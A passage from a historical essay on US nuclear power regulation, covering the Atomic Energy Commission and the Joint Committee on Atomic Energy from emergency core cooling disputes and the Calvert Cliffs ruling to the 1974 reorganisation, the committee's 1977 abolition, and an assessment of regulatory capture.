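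The Commission tightened its rules anyway. In December 1970 it required plants to keep their releases as low as practicable. In June 1971 it proposed design targets that would limit a plant's nearest neighbours to about 0.005 rem a year, a hundredth of the existing individual limit. Gofman and Tamplin were only part of the cause, since Minnesota had already tried to set much stricter limits for a plant at Monticello.

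In 1972 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences estimated that exposure to the full 0.17 rem would cause between 3,000 and 15,000 cancer deaths a year, most likely about 6,000, and judged the limit unnecessarily high. Gofman and Tamplin's first estimate was just above the top of that range, and their second was more than twice the top figure. They had been right, however, that the limit was too lax.

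### Emergency core cooling

A reactor keeps producing heat after its chain reaction stops because the radioactive material in the fuel continues to decay. Just after shutdown, this heat is about 7 per cent of full power, which in a large reactor is enough to melt the core if nothing cools it. If a main pipe breaks, the cooling water rushes out as steam. An emergency core cooling system then pumps in fresh water from above or below to cover the fuel before it melts.

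Until the mid-1960s the Commission treated this system as one safeguard among several, because it expected the containment building to hold in the radioactive material even if the core melted. By late 1966 its experts had realised that the molten core of a large reactor might break through the building. The emergency system then became the main protection for the public, although nobody had tested one in a real accident.

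In October 1966 the Commission set up a task force under William Ergen of Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Six of its members came from industry and five from laboratories and research institutes. Ergen warned the Safeguards Committee that this mix might make the report too optimistic, and he and a minority considered publishing a dissent until the others agreed to changes. The task force reported in October 1967 that a melted core could breach the containment, but that existing emergency systems would prevent the melting. The regulatory staff thought the evidence that these systems would prevent melting was too weak. The Commission published the report with a press release that gave no hint of the findings.

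The fuel's metal casing added to the worry. In most reactors it was made of zirconium, which reacts with steam at high temperatures. The reaction releases more heat and hydrogen that can explode, and it makes the metal brittle. If the casing shattered, the core could collapse into a heap that water could not cool. The system therefore had to cool the core well before the fuel reached its melting point.

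The Commission was counting on experiments at its Idaho test site to settle the question. The contractor, Phillips Petroleum, would start with a small electrically heated model of a reactor and finish by breaking a pipe in a real one. Under the 1967 plan, the tests with a nuclear core would run in 1971 and 1972. By early 1970 the Commission expected them in late 1974. It blamed poor management at Phillips, but it had also changed the programme's purpose and demanded higher-quality components, and it had less money to spend. The President's budget office had asked why the Commission needed more money for safety research when it was already licensing reactors it considered safe.

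Manufacturers said their designs were safe enough without much more research. The Safeguards Committee wanted better evidence before the plants under construction applied to operate. The regulatory staff agreed that it needed the research but did not think it should delay licences until the results came in. The Joint Committee knew the research was unfinished. Edson Case of the regulatory staff told it in 1967 that "it would be advantageous to have the final results" of the Idaho programme, though he added that the early analysis was already useful.

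In the small-scale tests of late 1970 and early 1971, engineers broke a pipe in the model, let the hot water escape and injected emergency water. Steam pressure kept the emergency water away from the core, and almost all of it flowed out through the break. The model was much simpler than a real reactor, so the tests did not prove that a real system would fail. But the Commission could no longer say that its experiments supported its confidence in emergency cooling.

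In June 1971 the Commission issued interim rules for emergency cooling systems without holding a hearing. Companies had to show by calculation that the fuel casing would stay below 2,300 degrees Fahrenheit after a pipe break. Two members of the Commission's regulatory staff, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, had argued that nobody could predict the systems' performance well enough to give a clear basis for licensing. Some safety specialists at Oak Ridge also had doubts.

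The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, attacked the interim rules, and in January 1972 the Commission opened public hearings that lasted eighteen months. According to *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson 2022), the participants included three states, several utilities, the four main reactor manufacturers and an alliance of sixty citizens' groups, and they produced 20,000 pages of testimony. The citizens' groups questioned the Commission's own experts and got the experts' doubts on the record. The testimony made clear that the staff were divided. The groups also accused the Commission of suppressing information and intimidating staff who disagreed. The charge of intimidation was harder to prove, but it badly hurt the Commission's reputation.

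The final rule, issued in January 1974, lowered the limit for the casing to 2,200 degrees and capped how much of the metal could react with steam. For the most serious breaks, companies also had to assume that emergency water injected while the reactor was still emptying would be lost, as it had been in Idaho. The rule applied to already licensed plants, which was rare for a major new requirement. When engineers finally ran the large test with a nuclear core, in December 1978, the fuel stayed cooler than their models had predicted. The Commission had probably been right that the systems would work, but it had licensed reactors for years without the evidence to show it.

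The Joint Committee did little to force a confrontation over reactor safety. It held its own hearings on the subject in 1973, when the Commission's had been running for about a year.

### Check or shield?

| Dispute | Who brought it into the open | What was at risk for the industry | Role of the Joint Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermi reactor, 1956 | A dissenting commissioner, then the committee | One project | Check |
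| Accident update, 1965 | An outside critic, then a lawyer's request | The insurance law and confidence in all large reactors | Shield |
| Radiation limits, 1969-71 | Two laboratory scientists | The rules for every plant | Shield |
| Emergency cooling, 1971-74 | Scientists and citizens' groups | The licences of every large reactor | Mostly a bystander |

The committee checked the AEC only in the Fermi case, where it changed the procedure but not the decision. The company kept its permit and built the reactor.

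The same men treated safety information differently once their jobs and the politics had changed. In 1956 Ramey sent back a safety letter rather than accept it in confidence, but in 1965 he asked journalists not to write about a safety study. Holifield quoted the Brookhaven figures against the insurance bill in 1957, but eight years later he approved a letter that left out the new figures. In 1956 Democrats controlled the committee, and its chairman detested the Commission's Republican chairman. In 1965 Democrats ran both bodies, and the committee's chairman was on good terms with Seaborg. The Commission had also offended the committee in 1956 by withholding a document, which touched on a legal right that members guarded closely.

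Party and personal rivalry probably explain why the committee challenged the Commission in 1956, but not why it went no further. Anderson was still feuding with Strauss when he sponsored a law that limited what the industry would have to pay after a disaster, and he put his reforms into the same bill. In 1966, when relations with the Commission were good, the committee still made it easier for accident victims to claim compensation. Under both hostile and friendly chairmen, the committee protected the public when it could do so without slowing the growth of nuclear power. The update, the radiation limits and emergency cooling all raised a question the committee did not want to ask, which was whether the Commission was licensing reactors too freely.

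## Why did the arrangement collapse between 1969 and 1977?

Opponents of nuclear power made little progress while they had to persuade either the Commission or the Joint Committee. After 1969 they increasingly took their case to judges, state officials and legislators whom neither body controlled.

Outsiders could already join the Commission's licensing hearings as intervenors, give evidence and cross-examine witnesses. But by the time a hearing opened, the Commission's staff had usually spent about a year on the application and agreed with the company on how to resolve the main problems. Gross (1976), in *The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*, wrote that the Commission rarely refused a permit and that intervenors saw the process as a "stacked deck". Some concluded that they could only delay a plant.

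### The Calvert Cliffs case

Opponents did not do much better in court at first. The unions lost the Fermi case in 1961. In January 1969 a federal appeals court agreed with the Commission that the agency had no authority over thermal pollution, the hot water that power stations discharge into rivers and bays. In both cases the judges were interpreting the Atomic Energy Act, which the Joint Committee had written.

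The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which took effect on 1 January 1970, gave opponents a different law to use. It required every federal agency to prepare a detailed statement on the environmental effects of its major actions. Because the bill covered the whole government, not mainly atomic energy, it did not have to go through the Joint Committee. Its chief Senate sponsor was Henry Jackson, who had pushed for the Hanford reactor as a member of the Joint Committee and sponsored NEPA as chairman of the Senate Interior Committee.

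The Commission took a narrow view of its new duties under NEPA. Its reviews of construction permits took about eighteen months on average in 1970, up from ten in 1967, and it feared environmental reviews would add to the delay. It also believed nuclear plants were better for the environment than coal plants. Howard Shapar, one of its lawyers, thought the law was ambiguous about whether the Commission now had to consider environmental effects in its licensing decisions, but that a court would probably rule that it did.

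The Commission published its rules in December 1970, and the Joint Committee approved of them. Companies and the Commission's staff would write environmental statements, but a licensing board would examine environmental issues only if somebody at the hearing disputed them. The Commission would rely on other agencies' standards for everything except radiation.

Three environmental groups challenged these rules over a power station with two 880-megawatt reactors that the Baltimore Gas and Electric Company was building at Calvert Cliffs, on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland. Scientists at Johns Hopkins University had warned that the station's hot water and radioactive tritium might harm the bay. A governor's commission and a study by the Maryland Academy of Sciences both concluded that it would probably not do serious damage. Walker recounts that the groups first considered suing over thermal pollution,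 but their lawyer, Anthony Roisman, advised that this could be very expensive. They instead asked the Commission to apply NEPA to the station, and went to court when it refused.

On 23 July 1971 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against the Commission on every major point. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that its "crabbed interpretation" of NEPA made "a mockery of the Act". In *Calvert Cliffs' Coord. Com. v. United States A. E. Com'n* (1971), he said that the Commission could not "sit back, like an umpire" and wait for somebody to object. The court ordered it to change its rules in four respects:

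- Licensing boards had to consider environmental effects in every case, even if nobody at the hearing raised them.
- The Commission could not exempt cases in which it had announced the hearing before 4 March 1971, as its rules did.
- The Commission had to assess the environmental effects itself, even if another agency had certified that a plant met its standards, and weigh them against the plant's benefits.
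- For plants already under construction, it had to review the effects before the operating licence stage and seriously consider halting work or requiring new equipment.

Harold Price, the director of regulation, told the commissioners that the ruling affected 83 reactors. Some people in the industry expected licensing to stop for up to a year. The Commission could have asked Congress to amend NEPA, but Walker thinks this had little chance of success. If the unions had won the Fermi case ten years earlier, the Joint Committee could have drafted an amendment to the Atomic Energy Act and sent it to both chambers. The committee had no such control over NEPA, and it advised the Commission to comply. On 26 August the Commission announced that it would not appeal.

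The Commission published new rules within about six weeks of the ruling. A company now had to compare the environmental harms and benefits of a proposed plant and estimate the effects of a range of accidents. The Commission excluded the most severe accidents because it thought them too improbable. The ruling therefore made it consider problems such as the effect of a plant's hot water on fish, but not the kind of disaster that Brookhaven's scientists had studied in 1964 and 1965.

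The Environmental Law Reporter's *Landmark decision on the National Environmental Policy Act* (1971) described the ruling as implicitly putting all other federal agencies on notice. Walker notes that the Army Corps of Engineers, which built dams and other projects, had responded to NEPA much more willingly than the Commission had. The Commission's interest in development therefore does not fully explain its resistance. Walker blames its shortage of staff, its fear of delay and its confidence that nuclear plants were already clean, and he calls its narrow reading of the law a "major blunder".

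### Other agencies, states and committees

The Environmental Protection Agency, which opened in December 1970, took over the Commission's job of setting general limits on radiation in the environment, though the Commission still regulated the plants. In May 1971 the new agency issued a compromise ruling on radon, a radioactive gas, in uranium mines. The Commission had spent years arguing against limits that might close many mines and leave the industry short of fuel.

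States had less success when they challenged the Commission directly. Minnesota lost its case over the Monticello plant in December 1970, when a federal court ruled that only the federal government could set radiation limits. Maryland limited radiation releases from Calvert Cliffs to 1 per cent of what the Commission allowed, though Walker doubts that the state had the legal authority to do so.

However, states could decide whether they needed another power station. Benson describes how opponents used state energy planning to attack the economic case for nuclear plants and local politicians built careers on opposing the plants.

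Other congressional committees began to examine the Commission. John Dingell, a Democratic representative from Michigan, held hearings on how agencies were carrying out NEPA. When James Ramey explained that the Commission would rely on other agencies' judgement, Dingell told him that if the Commission did nothing more, it was "in great trouble". Ramey, a former staff director of the Joint Committee, now had to answer to legislators outside it.

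### How a policy monopoly ends

In their 1991 article "Agenda Dynamics and Policy Subsystems", the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argue that a small group can control a policy for decades and then lose control of it quickly. Their main case is nuclear power.

*Agendas and Instability in American Politics*, the book that followed in 1993, called such control a "policy monopoly". It depends on institutions that make the decisions and keep other people out, and on an attractive idea that gives outsiders little reason to interfere. For nuclear power, the Commission and the Joint Committee made the decisions, and the idea was that peaceful atoms would provide cheap electricity. In a national telephone survey in spring 1960, 64 per cent of people favoured using atomic power to make electricity and only 6 per cent opposed it.

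Baumgartner and Jones call any institution that can make decisions on an issue a "venue". People who lose in one venue look for another where officials may see the issue differently. For example, the Commission's engineers saw Calvert Cliffs mainly as a source of electricity, but the appeals court had to treat it as a federal decision with environmental costs. A victory in the new venue attracts publicity and makes the policy look worse, which encourages other institutions to get involved. Eventually, people who do not support the industry gain a real say in the decisions. Baumgartner and Jones call this "subsystem collapse".

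The theory fits the events after 1969 well. It also explains how opponents could lose so often and still win overall, since they could keep trying new venues and the industry had to defend itself in all of them. But it explains less about why the change began when it did. Walker gives more weight to the surge of reactor orders after 1965, which brought much larger plants to many more communities. The growth of the environmental movement and the public's declining trust in government during the Vietnam War also mattered.

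Baumgartner and Jones probably exaggerated the change in public opinion. In *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (1991), their proposal for the book, they wrote that by the mid-1970s Americans were firmly convinced that nuclear power was dangerous. Yet in 1976 the industry's side won state votes on nuclear power in California, Arizona, Colorado, Montana, Ohio, Oregon and Washington, according to Electrical World's *Industry wins nuclear battles, but war goes on*. Opponents broke the monopoly by persuading enough judges, officials and legislators, without winning over most voters in those states.

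### Schlesinger and Ray

Two days before the Calvert Cliffs ruling, President Nixon announced that James Schlesinger, from his budget office, would replace Glenn Seaborg as the Commission's chairman. The ruling therefore cannot explain the appointment, though it gave Schlesinger a strong reason to change the Commission's approach. Schlesinger soon decided to replace Price, who had run the regulatory staff for many years and announced his retirement on 14 October 1971.

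On 20 October Schlesinger told a meeting of the industry's trade association and the American Nuclear Society in Bal Harbour, Florida, that the Commission had been right to foster and protect the industry in its early years, but that the industry was now approaching maturity. He said the industry should not expect the Commission to fight its "political, social, and commercial battles", and that the Commission would act as "a referee serving the public interest".

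Schlesinger's speech set out a new policy, but the Commission still had its dual mandate. His promise also applied more to the industry than to the Joint Committee, whose influence over the Commission he did not mention in the passages that Walker quotes.

Dixy Lee Ray, a marine biologist from Washington State, became chairman of the Commission in early 1973 and challenged the committee directly. In May she reorganised the Commission's staff without the committee's approval. She moved safety research to a separate division from the one that developed reactors, where it had remained since the 1961 reorganisation. Milton Shaw, the head of the reactor division, resigned.

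The committee could not agree on a response. According to the Congressional Research Service, some members and staff were annoyed that Ray had not consulted them, while others admired her leadership. A chairman with enough support among the commissioners could prevail when the committee was split.

The Joint Committee's members disagreed about its future. Some wanted to turn it into a joint committee on all forms of energy, and others wanted to keep it as it was. A few had begun to worry about reactor safety, which weakened the committee's shared sense of mission.

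### The split of October 1974

Earlier in 1974 a House committee led by Richard Bolling, a Missouri Democrat, had recommended taking civilian nuclear power away from the Joint Committee. The House did not go that far, but on 8 October it gave its Committee on Interior and Insular Affairs the job of continuously reviewing non-military nuclear energy, including nuclear waste. The Joint Committee kept its power over bills but lost its monopoly on overseeing the programme.

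Three days later President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act, which broke up the Commission. According to the Senate report on the bill, it was meant to bring the government's scattered energy research into a single agency and to strengthen the regulation of nuclear power. The new research agency would combine the Commission's laboratories and technical staff with programmes from the Interior Department and elsewhere.

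Nixon asked for a general energy research agency in June 1973. Congress became much more willing to create one after Arab oil producers cut off supplies to the United States that October. An agency that worked mainly on nuclear power now looked too narrow for a country that also wanted more coal, oil and solar power.

The political scientist James Everett Katz identified four groups that shaped the new agency, in a 1984 book quoted by the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights:

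| Group | What it wanted |
|---|---|
| Supporters of nuclear power | Continued development of nuclear energy in every form |
| People concerned with energy policy in general | One agency to plan research and set long-term goals |
| Opponents of nuclear power | A safety agency separate from development |
| Supporters of coal, oil and solar power | Money and attention for their own forms of energy |

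Each group could support at least part of the plan, so Congress passed a reform it had long resisted. Atomic Insights uses Katz's account to argue that fossil fuel interests did at least as much as the political left to slow nuclear power. But the quoted passages show only that supporters of other fuels wanted a larger share of research spending, which is weaker evidence for that claim than a plan to obstruct reactors would be.

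Chet Holifield, the committee member who had done most to defend nuclear power, helped carry the bill to split the commission through the House. He also chaired the Government Operations Committee, which handled the bill because it reorganised the executive branch. His support suggests that the split was not simply a victory for critics of nuclear power. The law separated the regulators from an agency that promoted the industry, but it also moved nuclear research into a large new agency devoted to developing energy.

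### The committee loses its powers

In July 1974 Senator Stuart Symington proposed that the committee's senators report to the whole Senate twice a session on nuclear weapons, energy and policy. Melvin Price, the committee's chairman, introduced a version that covered both chambers. The committee then replaced both bills with its own, which required only one report a year and became law. In papers prepared for Ford, the Office of Management and Budget noted that many members of Congress felt "inadequately informed".

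Ford signed the bill in December. The reports had to use unclassified material where possible, but the committee chose what to report, and members outside it still could not see the secret documents.

The committee had also lost many of its leading members. Holifield and Craig Hosmer left Congress at the end of 1974, along with five others who had been listed as committee members in October. The committee's members now had to answer for a nuclear programme that much of Congress no longer accepted without question.

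In February 1976 three General Electric engineers and Robert Pollard of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission resigned over reactor safety. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy held hearings on their charges, and the first volume of its record, *Investigation of Charges Relating to Nuclear Reactor Safety* (1976), runs to 1,037 pages. The committee was giving critics a fuller hearing than Gofman had received in 1970, but by 1976 they could get attention without it.

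Other legislators were investigating the programme. In June 1976 the chairman of a House Interior subcommittee asked for an inquiry into a pamphlet, "Shedding Light on Facts About Nuclear Energy", which the new research agency had distributed before California's vote on nuclear power. GAO, the auditing office of Congress, examined the agency's conduct.

Common Cause then published *Stacking the Deck*, the report that made the "huckster" charge. It argued that Congress should abolish the committee because no other joint committee could draft legislation and because the arrangement might be unconstitutional. The constitutional argument was speculative, since no court had struck the committee down in thirty years. But the report gave House reformers a simple case against the committee, and critics in both parties were making similar complaints. Some also accused the committee of doing too little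 to stop nuclear technology from spreading to other countries.

Three more senators on the October 1974 list left Congress after the 1976 elections. Symington and the committee's chairman, John Pastore, retired, and Joseph Montoya of New Mexico lost his seat. Ten of the list's eighteen members had now gone.

On 4 January 1977, the first day of the new Congress, the House adopted rules that took away the joint committee's power over legislation. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Joint Committees* (2017) gives this as the date the committee ended, although it still existed in law. The House divided the joint committee's work among committees dealing with defence, the interior, commerce, science and foreign affairs. The Senate moved its share to its own committees in February.

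The Congressional Research Service quotes a newspaper report that House Democrats had shown "the determination of liberals to slow down the development of nuclear energy". The Service applies the quotation to the formal abolition in August, but the wording fits the House's earlier decision better. Concerns about nuclear waste and the spread of nuclear weapons abroad also influenced the Democrats.

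Abolishing the committee itself required a law. The Senate passed the bill on 31 March 1977, and the House passed an amended version on 5 August, which the Senate accepted the same day. President Carter signed it on 20 September. The committee's end can plausibly be dated to January, when it lost its power in the House, to August, when Congress voted to abolish it, or to September, when the abolition became law.

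Congress transferred most of the Joint Committee's legal rights to its successor committees. *Public Law 95-110* (1977) required the Secretary of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to keep the relevant committees of both chambers "fully and currently informed", so several committees in each chamber now had the information that the Joint Committee had kept largely to itself. These committees could still borrow staff from other agencies, but they now had to pay for them and get written permission from an administrative committee in their own chamber.

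### Why the agency fell first

Criticism of reactor safety was the main argument for separating regulation from promotion. The Joint Committee had considered a separate regulator in 1957 and 1961 and rejected it both times, but by the early 1970s, the doubts that came out in the emergency cooling hearings had made the argument harder to dismiss. Safety criticism probably explains why Congress created a separate safety regulator in 1974, but not why so many supporters of nuclear power agreed to it.

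The energy shortage explains more of that agreement and the timing. It gave people who cared little about reactor safety a reason to reorganise the Commission, and it let supporters of nuclear power accept the change without admitting that the Commission had failed. Environmental law had already weakened the Commission by making it answer to the courts, but the Commission could have continued under NEPA without being broken up.

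Turnover in Congress helps explain the end of the committee, but not the split, since Holifield was still in the House and supported it. Many members who had built the committee's influence had gone by January 1977, and most of their replacements lacked a comparable record or seniority to protect it. The House also had its own reasons to take back the committee's work. In 2004 Roll Call's *Panel That Folded in 1977 Is Suddenly Hot Again* reported that both chambers had spent decades reclaiming the authority they had given to joint committees.

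Congress abolished the agency before the committee partly because the agency was easier to abolish. The White House supported the reorganisation, and the bill went through the Government Operations committees, so the Joint Committee could not hold it up as it could an ordinary atomic energy bill. Unlike the commissioners, the committee's members had votes in Congress, and any attempt to abolish the committee in 1974 would have had to overcome senior legislators in both chambers, including Holifield, Pastore and Jackson.

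Breaking up the Commission then weakened the committee. For nearly thirty years the committee had overseen one agency that worked almost entirely on atomic energy. After January 1975 it shared responsibility for a research agency with other committees, which had a reasonable claim because the agency also worked on coal and solar power. The committee's exclusive control of atomic energy was much harder to defend once nuclear power was handled as one part of energy policy.

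## Was it capture, and if so, who captured whom?

Common Cause called the Joint Committee a "huckster" in 1976, implying that its members were selling somebody else's product. The committee did help the nuclear industry. But members who believed in nuclear power and owed the companies nothing would have done the same, so the help does not show who influenced whom.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, offer a demanding test. Anyone who claims that an industry captured a regulator should:

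- give an account of the public interest that other people could argue against and show to be wrong (a "defeasible" account);
- show that policy shifted away from the public interest and towards the industry's;
- show that the industry acted deliberately to bring about the shift, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

The last requirement is the hardest to meet. An industry can gain from a policy through coincidence or an official's mistake, or because a good policy happens to suit it. Carpenter and Moss cite an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of railroad regulation because he expected the new regulators to come round to the railroads' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture, although it contains only one man's prediction. The word "huckster" is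 similar evidence, because it is memorable but does not show how the companies influenced the committee.

Carpenter and Moss admit that their standard may miss some real cases. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the airline business, comes closest to meeting it among American agencies, and even there they find the airlines' role hard to prove. The atomic industry may therefore have had a great deal of influence even if its case falls short of the standard.

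### The test, step by step

Carpenter suggested in ProMarket that the public interest could be found in statutes that Congress has passed, the President has signed and the courts have upheld. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 directed the Commission to encourage private use of atomic energy as far as public health and safety allowed. By this standard, helping companies build reactors served the public interest, and evidence of capture would be decisions in which the Commission put the companies' interests ahead of safety or the law.

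An economist who measures the public interest by cost could reject this account and conclude that policy had gone wrong by 1954. The journalist William Lanouette (1985) reports that in the early 1950s the utility Commonwealth Edison estimated the cost of a coal-fired plant at about $77 per kilowatt of capacity and a nuclear plant at $277. Supporters of the programme would also count the benefit of staying ahead of the Soviet Union, though nobody could put a price on it.

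On the statutory account, the Fermi permit of 1956 was not a departure from the law, because the Supreme Court upheld the Commission's two-step licensing. The handling of the 1965 accident study probably was, because the Commission had a legal duty to keep the committee fully informed but sent it a letter without the damage figures. The Commission's reliance on emergency cooling systems that nobody had properly tested is harder to classify, since its experts disagreed about how much evidence "adequate protection" required. The clearest departure is the Commission's rule on environmental reviews, which a federal appeals court found unlawful in the Calvert Cliffs case.

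The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* points out that there is no accepted standard for how many departures make an agency captured, and asks whether one slightly weakened rule would be enough. Carpenter and Moss require policy to shift "consistently or repeatedly". Two fairly clear departures and one arguable one between 1965 and 1971, all convenient for the companies, come close to meeting that requirement.

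The evidence that the industry caused these departures is uneven. It is strongest for the accident study, because the industry's reactor safety committee asked the Commission to reduce the study to generalities and the Commission published no numbers. But the Commission's own reactor developers already feared that opponents would use the figures, so the industry was asking for what officials already wanted. On emergency cooling, the manufacturers argued that their designs were safe enough without much more research, while the Commission had its own reasons to avoid delay. Walker explains the environmental rules by the Commission's own worries and convictions, and that explanation does not require pressure from companies.

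In *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, his chapter of the book, Carpenter warns that an agency's decisions can match an industry's wishes for reasons other than capture. Their interests may coincide, or the agency may have good reason to give weight to the firms' circumstances. Both explanations are plausible here, because the Commission had a legal duty to encourage reactor construction.

If this was capture, it was probably what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, in which regulation serves the public less well than it should but better than no regulation would, because companies still had to analyse possible accidents and submit their designs to the Reactor Safeguards Committee. Under strong capture, the public would be better off abolishing the regulation or replacing both the policy and the agency. Congress did replace the Commission in 1974, but the energy shortage was one of its main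 reasons, so the decision is not enough to show how badly regulation was working.

Any capture would also have been "corrosive", meaning that companies weakened rules that cost them money. George Stigler, by contrast, worried mainly about an industry using regulation to keep out competitors.

### Did the industry capture both bodies?

The case for this explanation begins before a commercial industry existed. In 1947 David Lilienthal, the Commission's first chairman, announced an advisory group of senior people from electric power and industrial research companies, led by James Parker, the president of Detroit Edison. Its members could look through secret work for commercial possibilities. According to Mazuzan and Walker, the group asked for more declassification and more contact between the Commission and companies. In 1950 Charles Thomas of the Monsanto Chemical Company proposed that Monsanto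 build reactors at its own expense to produce both electricity and plutonium, and sell the plutonium to the government. The Commission then began giving companies' engineers security clearances to study its reactor data.

The Joint Committee also listened to the companies, which had plenty of chances to shape the law that would regulate them. In 1952 the committee's staff compiled a document of some 400 pages on private atomic power, including an informal poll of executives, officials, scientists and lawyers. At the committee's hearings in the summer of 1953, more than fifty people spoke for forty-six companies, organisations and government agencies. Its counsel, George Norris, who had long experience in industry, helped write the parts of the 1954 Act that let private companies into atomic energy.

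Writers on iron triangles put more weight on exchange than on any single act of lobbying. The political scientist James Temples, who in 1980 described nuclear power as a "subgovernment in transition", is one of them. On this view, bribery was unnecessary because companies received contracts, subsidised research and favourable laws; legislators received spending in their districts; and the Commission received political protection.

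Contracts are the best-documented part of the exchange. General Electric and Westinghouse ran government plants and laboratories before they sold reactors to utilities. According to Lanouette, the Commission was to pay 85 per cent of the cost at Shippingport. But this money went from the government to the companies. Common Cause's charge would be much stronger with evidence that companies paid for members' votes through campaign contributions, but the case for capture rests mainly on contracts and shared interests.

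Careers are also weaker evidence of industry control than the phrase "revolving door" suggests. Kenneth Davis left the Commission's reactor division for the engineering firm Bechtel, and Rogers McCullough supervised the Commission's safety reviewers while on leave from Monsanto. Both moves created obvious conflicts of interest. But the revolving door that POWER describes linked the Commission with the committee's staff, and its main example is James Ramey. He began as a lawyer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, which many private utilities saw as a threat. His career helps explain why the two bodies worked so closely, but it is poor evidence that private companies controlled them.

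Carpenter and Moss also discuss "cultural capture", in which regulators come to think like the companies they regulate. By the same test, this counts as capture only if the companies set out to change the regulators' thinking. In the atomic case, the government did much of the teaching, because the leading manufacturers had learned about reactors in its laboratories.

The 1954 Act gave the industry only part of what it wanted, which suggests that the industry did not control policy in the 1950s. Companies won the right to own reactors, which they had sought for years. But the committee insisted that the government keep ownership of uranium and plutonium fuel, against the wishes of both the industry and the Commission. Congress also required companies to license certain patents to others for five years, so that the few firms with experience as government contractors could not monopolise the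 business. Alfred Iddles, president of the equipment manufacturer Babcock and Wilcox, told the committee that government ownership of the fuel and parts of the licensing system would put investors off.

The most successful 1954 lobbyists Lanouette mentions represented coal, a rival of atomic power. They did not want to compete with federal atomic plants and pressed Congress to stop the government from selling electricity generated at its research and military sites. The final Act restricted such sales. This also benefited private utilities, which did not want to compete with the government either.

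The case for industry capture is stronger after 1965. Utilities were ordering many large reactors, and safety rules could delay or change plants that companies had already designed and sold. The industry's safety committee saw drafts of the accident study that the public could not. The companies had a great deal of influence, but it had limits. In 1971 the Commission proposed much stricter limits on radiation from nuclear plants, and in 1974 it tightened its rules on emergency cooling, even for plants that already had licences. By then critics had forced the issue in public.

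### Did the committee lead, with the industry following?

Green and Rosenthal wrote that the committee had "a positive sense of mission", which suggests that its members did not need the industry to tell them what to do. The Congressional Research Service quotes the political scientist H. L. Nieburg, who reported that the committee had received credit for "almost all of the developments in the domestic atomic power program". It also quotes a reference book on Congress that describes the Commission as little more than an operating board carrying out the committee's policies. Two committee members proposed a $200,000 study of a reactor under the Capitol to supply heat and power.

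The companies were often less eager. At hearings in 1955, witnesses said they might need the government's help with accident insurance. Representative Chet Holifield complained that the companies that had campaigned for private atomic power were "suddenly becoming a little coy" and "putting their big toe in the water".

Holifield's irritation came partly from an older dispute about who should supply the country's electricity. Herbert Marks, a former general counsel of the Commission, reported in *Public Power and Atomic Power Development* that private utilities had about 65 per cent of the country's generating capacity in 1954, down from 75 per cent in 1932. The share held by public systems and cooperatives had grown from 4 or 5 per cent to nearly 20 per cent. Almost half of that public supply came from federal dams, which had provided less than 1 per cent of the country's capacity in 1932.

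The growth followed from federal policy. The government built dams, sold the electricity, and usually gave publicly owned systems and cooperatives priority in buying it. Cheap federal power encouraged towns to start their own systems, and some private companies had to sell out to them. Supporters also saw public power as a "yardstick" for judging whether private companies charged fair prices.

The same argument could apply to atomic power. The government had paid to develop the technology and owned all the nuclear fuel, much as it claimed a property right in the water falling at its dams, so one could see atomic energy as a public resource that the government should develop for everyone. Public power groups told Congress in 1954 that it was too early to weaken the government's monopoly, and Holifield and Representative Melvin Price took a similar view in a separate report on the bill. Private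 utilities had good reason to fear that federal reactors would take customers from them, as federal dams had done.

The Gore-Holifield bill of 1956, which would have had the government build reactors itself, revived this dispute. Holifield sponsored it with Senator Albert Gore of Tennessee, another Democrat on the Joint Committee, and the House rejected it by only twelve votes.

The bill is strong evidence that the industry had not captured the whole committee. Some of the committee's most influential members wanted the government to compete with private utilities, and they nearly won in the House. The bill also shows that their commitment to nuclear power did not depend on the companies' success. Holifield wanted reactors built whether or not private companies were ready to build them.

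However, the bill's defeat suggests a limit to the committee's leadership. Its members disagreed about who should own the reactors, and the private utilities got the result they preferred. The utilities may have influenced some votes, but they also had a sympathetic administration. In 1953 Eisenhower's National Security Council had already pressed for private development with government assistance, although the Commission's staff had at first favoured the reverse.

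The Commission's chairman, Strauss, also took the lead with the companies at times. According to Lanouette, he brought Westinghouse together with the Duquesne Light Company for the Shippingport project, and in 1955 he had Detroit Edison's president, Walker Cisler, fly home from a conference in Geneva to apply for a licence for the Fermi reactor. Strauss was one of the committee's worst enemies, so the push for reactors did not come from the committee alone.

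The origins of the Price-Anderson Act show how hard it is to tell who led and who followed. During the hearings on the 1954 Act, Francis McCune of General Electric raised the problem of liability for accidents, but Congress did not deal with it then. In 1955 the Commission asked companies for their views. General Electric wanted prompt legislation, and Commonwealth Edison wanted the government to cover losses above a large limit. Westinghouse, Detroit Edison and Consolidated Edison of New York were willing to wait. The president of Consolidated Edison said the lack of insurance would not stop his company's reactor, though it might deter smaller firms.

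In January 1956 a panel appointed by the committee and led by the newspaper publisher Robert McKinney called federal insurance "a threat to private atomic enterprise, not a benefit". The Commission's staff also saw no need to act yet. But Price feared a deadlock and told the committee's staff to look into federal insurance. Within days Cisler, whose company had been prepared to wait, called insurance an "absolute necessity", and Willis Gale of Commonwealth Edison asked, "why not have the risk shared by all the people".

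The companies asked for help, the Commission hesitated, and members of the committee pushed the matter forward. Clinton Anderson, the committee's chairman at the time, knew the subject from running an insurance agency in New Mexico. This sequence is consistent with the committee either leading the industry or responding to it.

If Congress badly wants reactors and only private companies may own them, a company can win better terms by threatening not to build. General Electric did this in 1957 when it threatened to stop work on the Dresden power station. Holifield seems to have understood the tactic in 1955. Consolidated Edison was planning a reactor without direct federal aid, which suggests at least some companies needed less help than others demanded. The industry's reluctance in the 1950s is therefore weaker evidence of its independence from policy than it first appears.

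After 1965 utilities were ordering reactors quickly and needed much less encouragement. The committee no longer led the industry as it had in the 1950s, but its members still shared the industry's hopes. If they had led out of conviction, one would expect them to defend the programme they had built, and they did. Holifield's hostility to John Gofman in 1970 is easy to explain this way.

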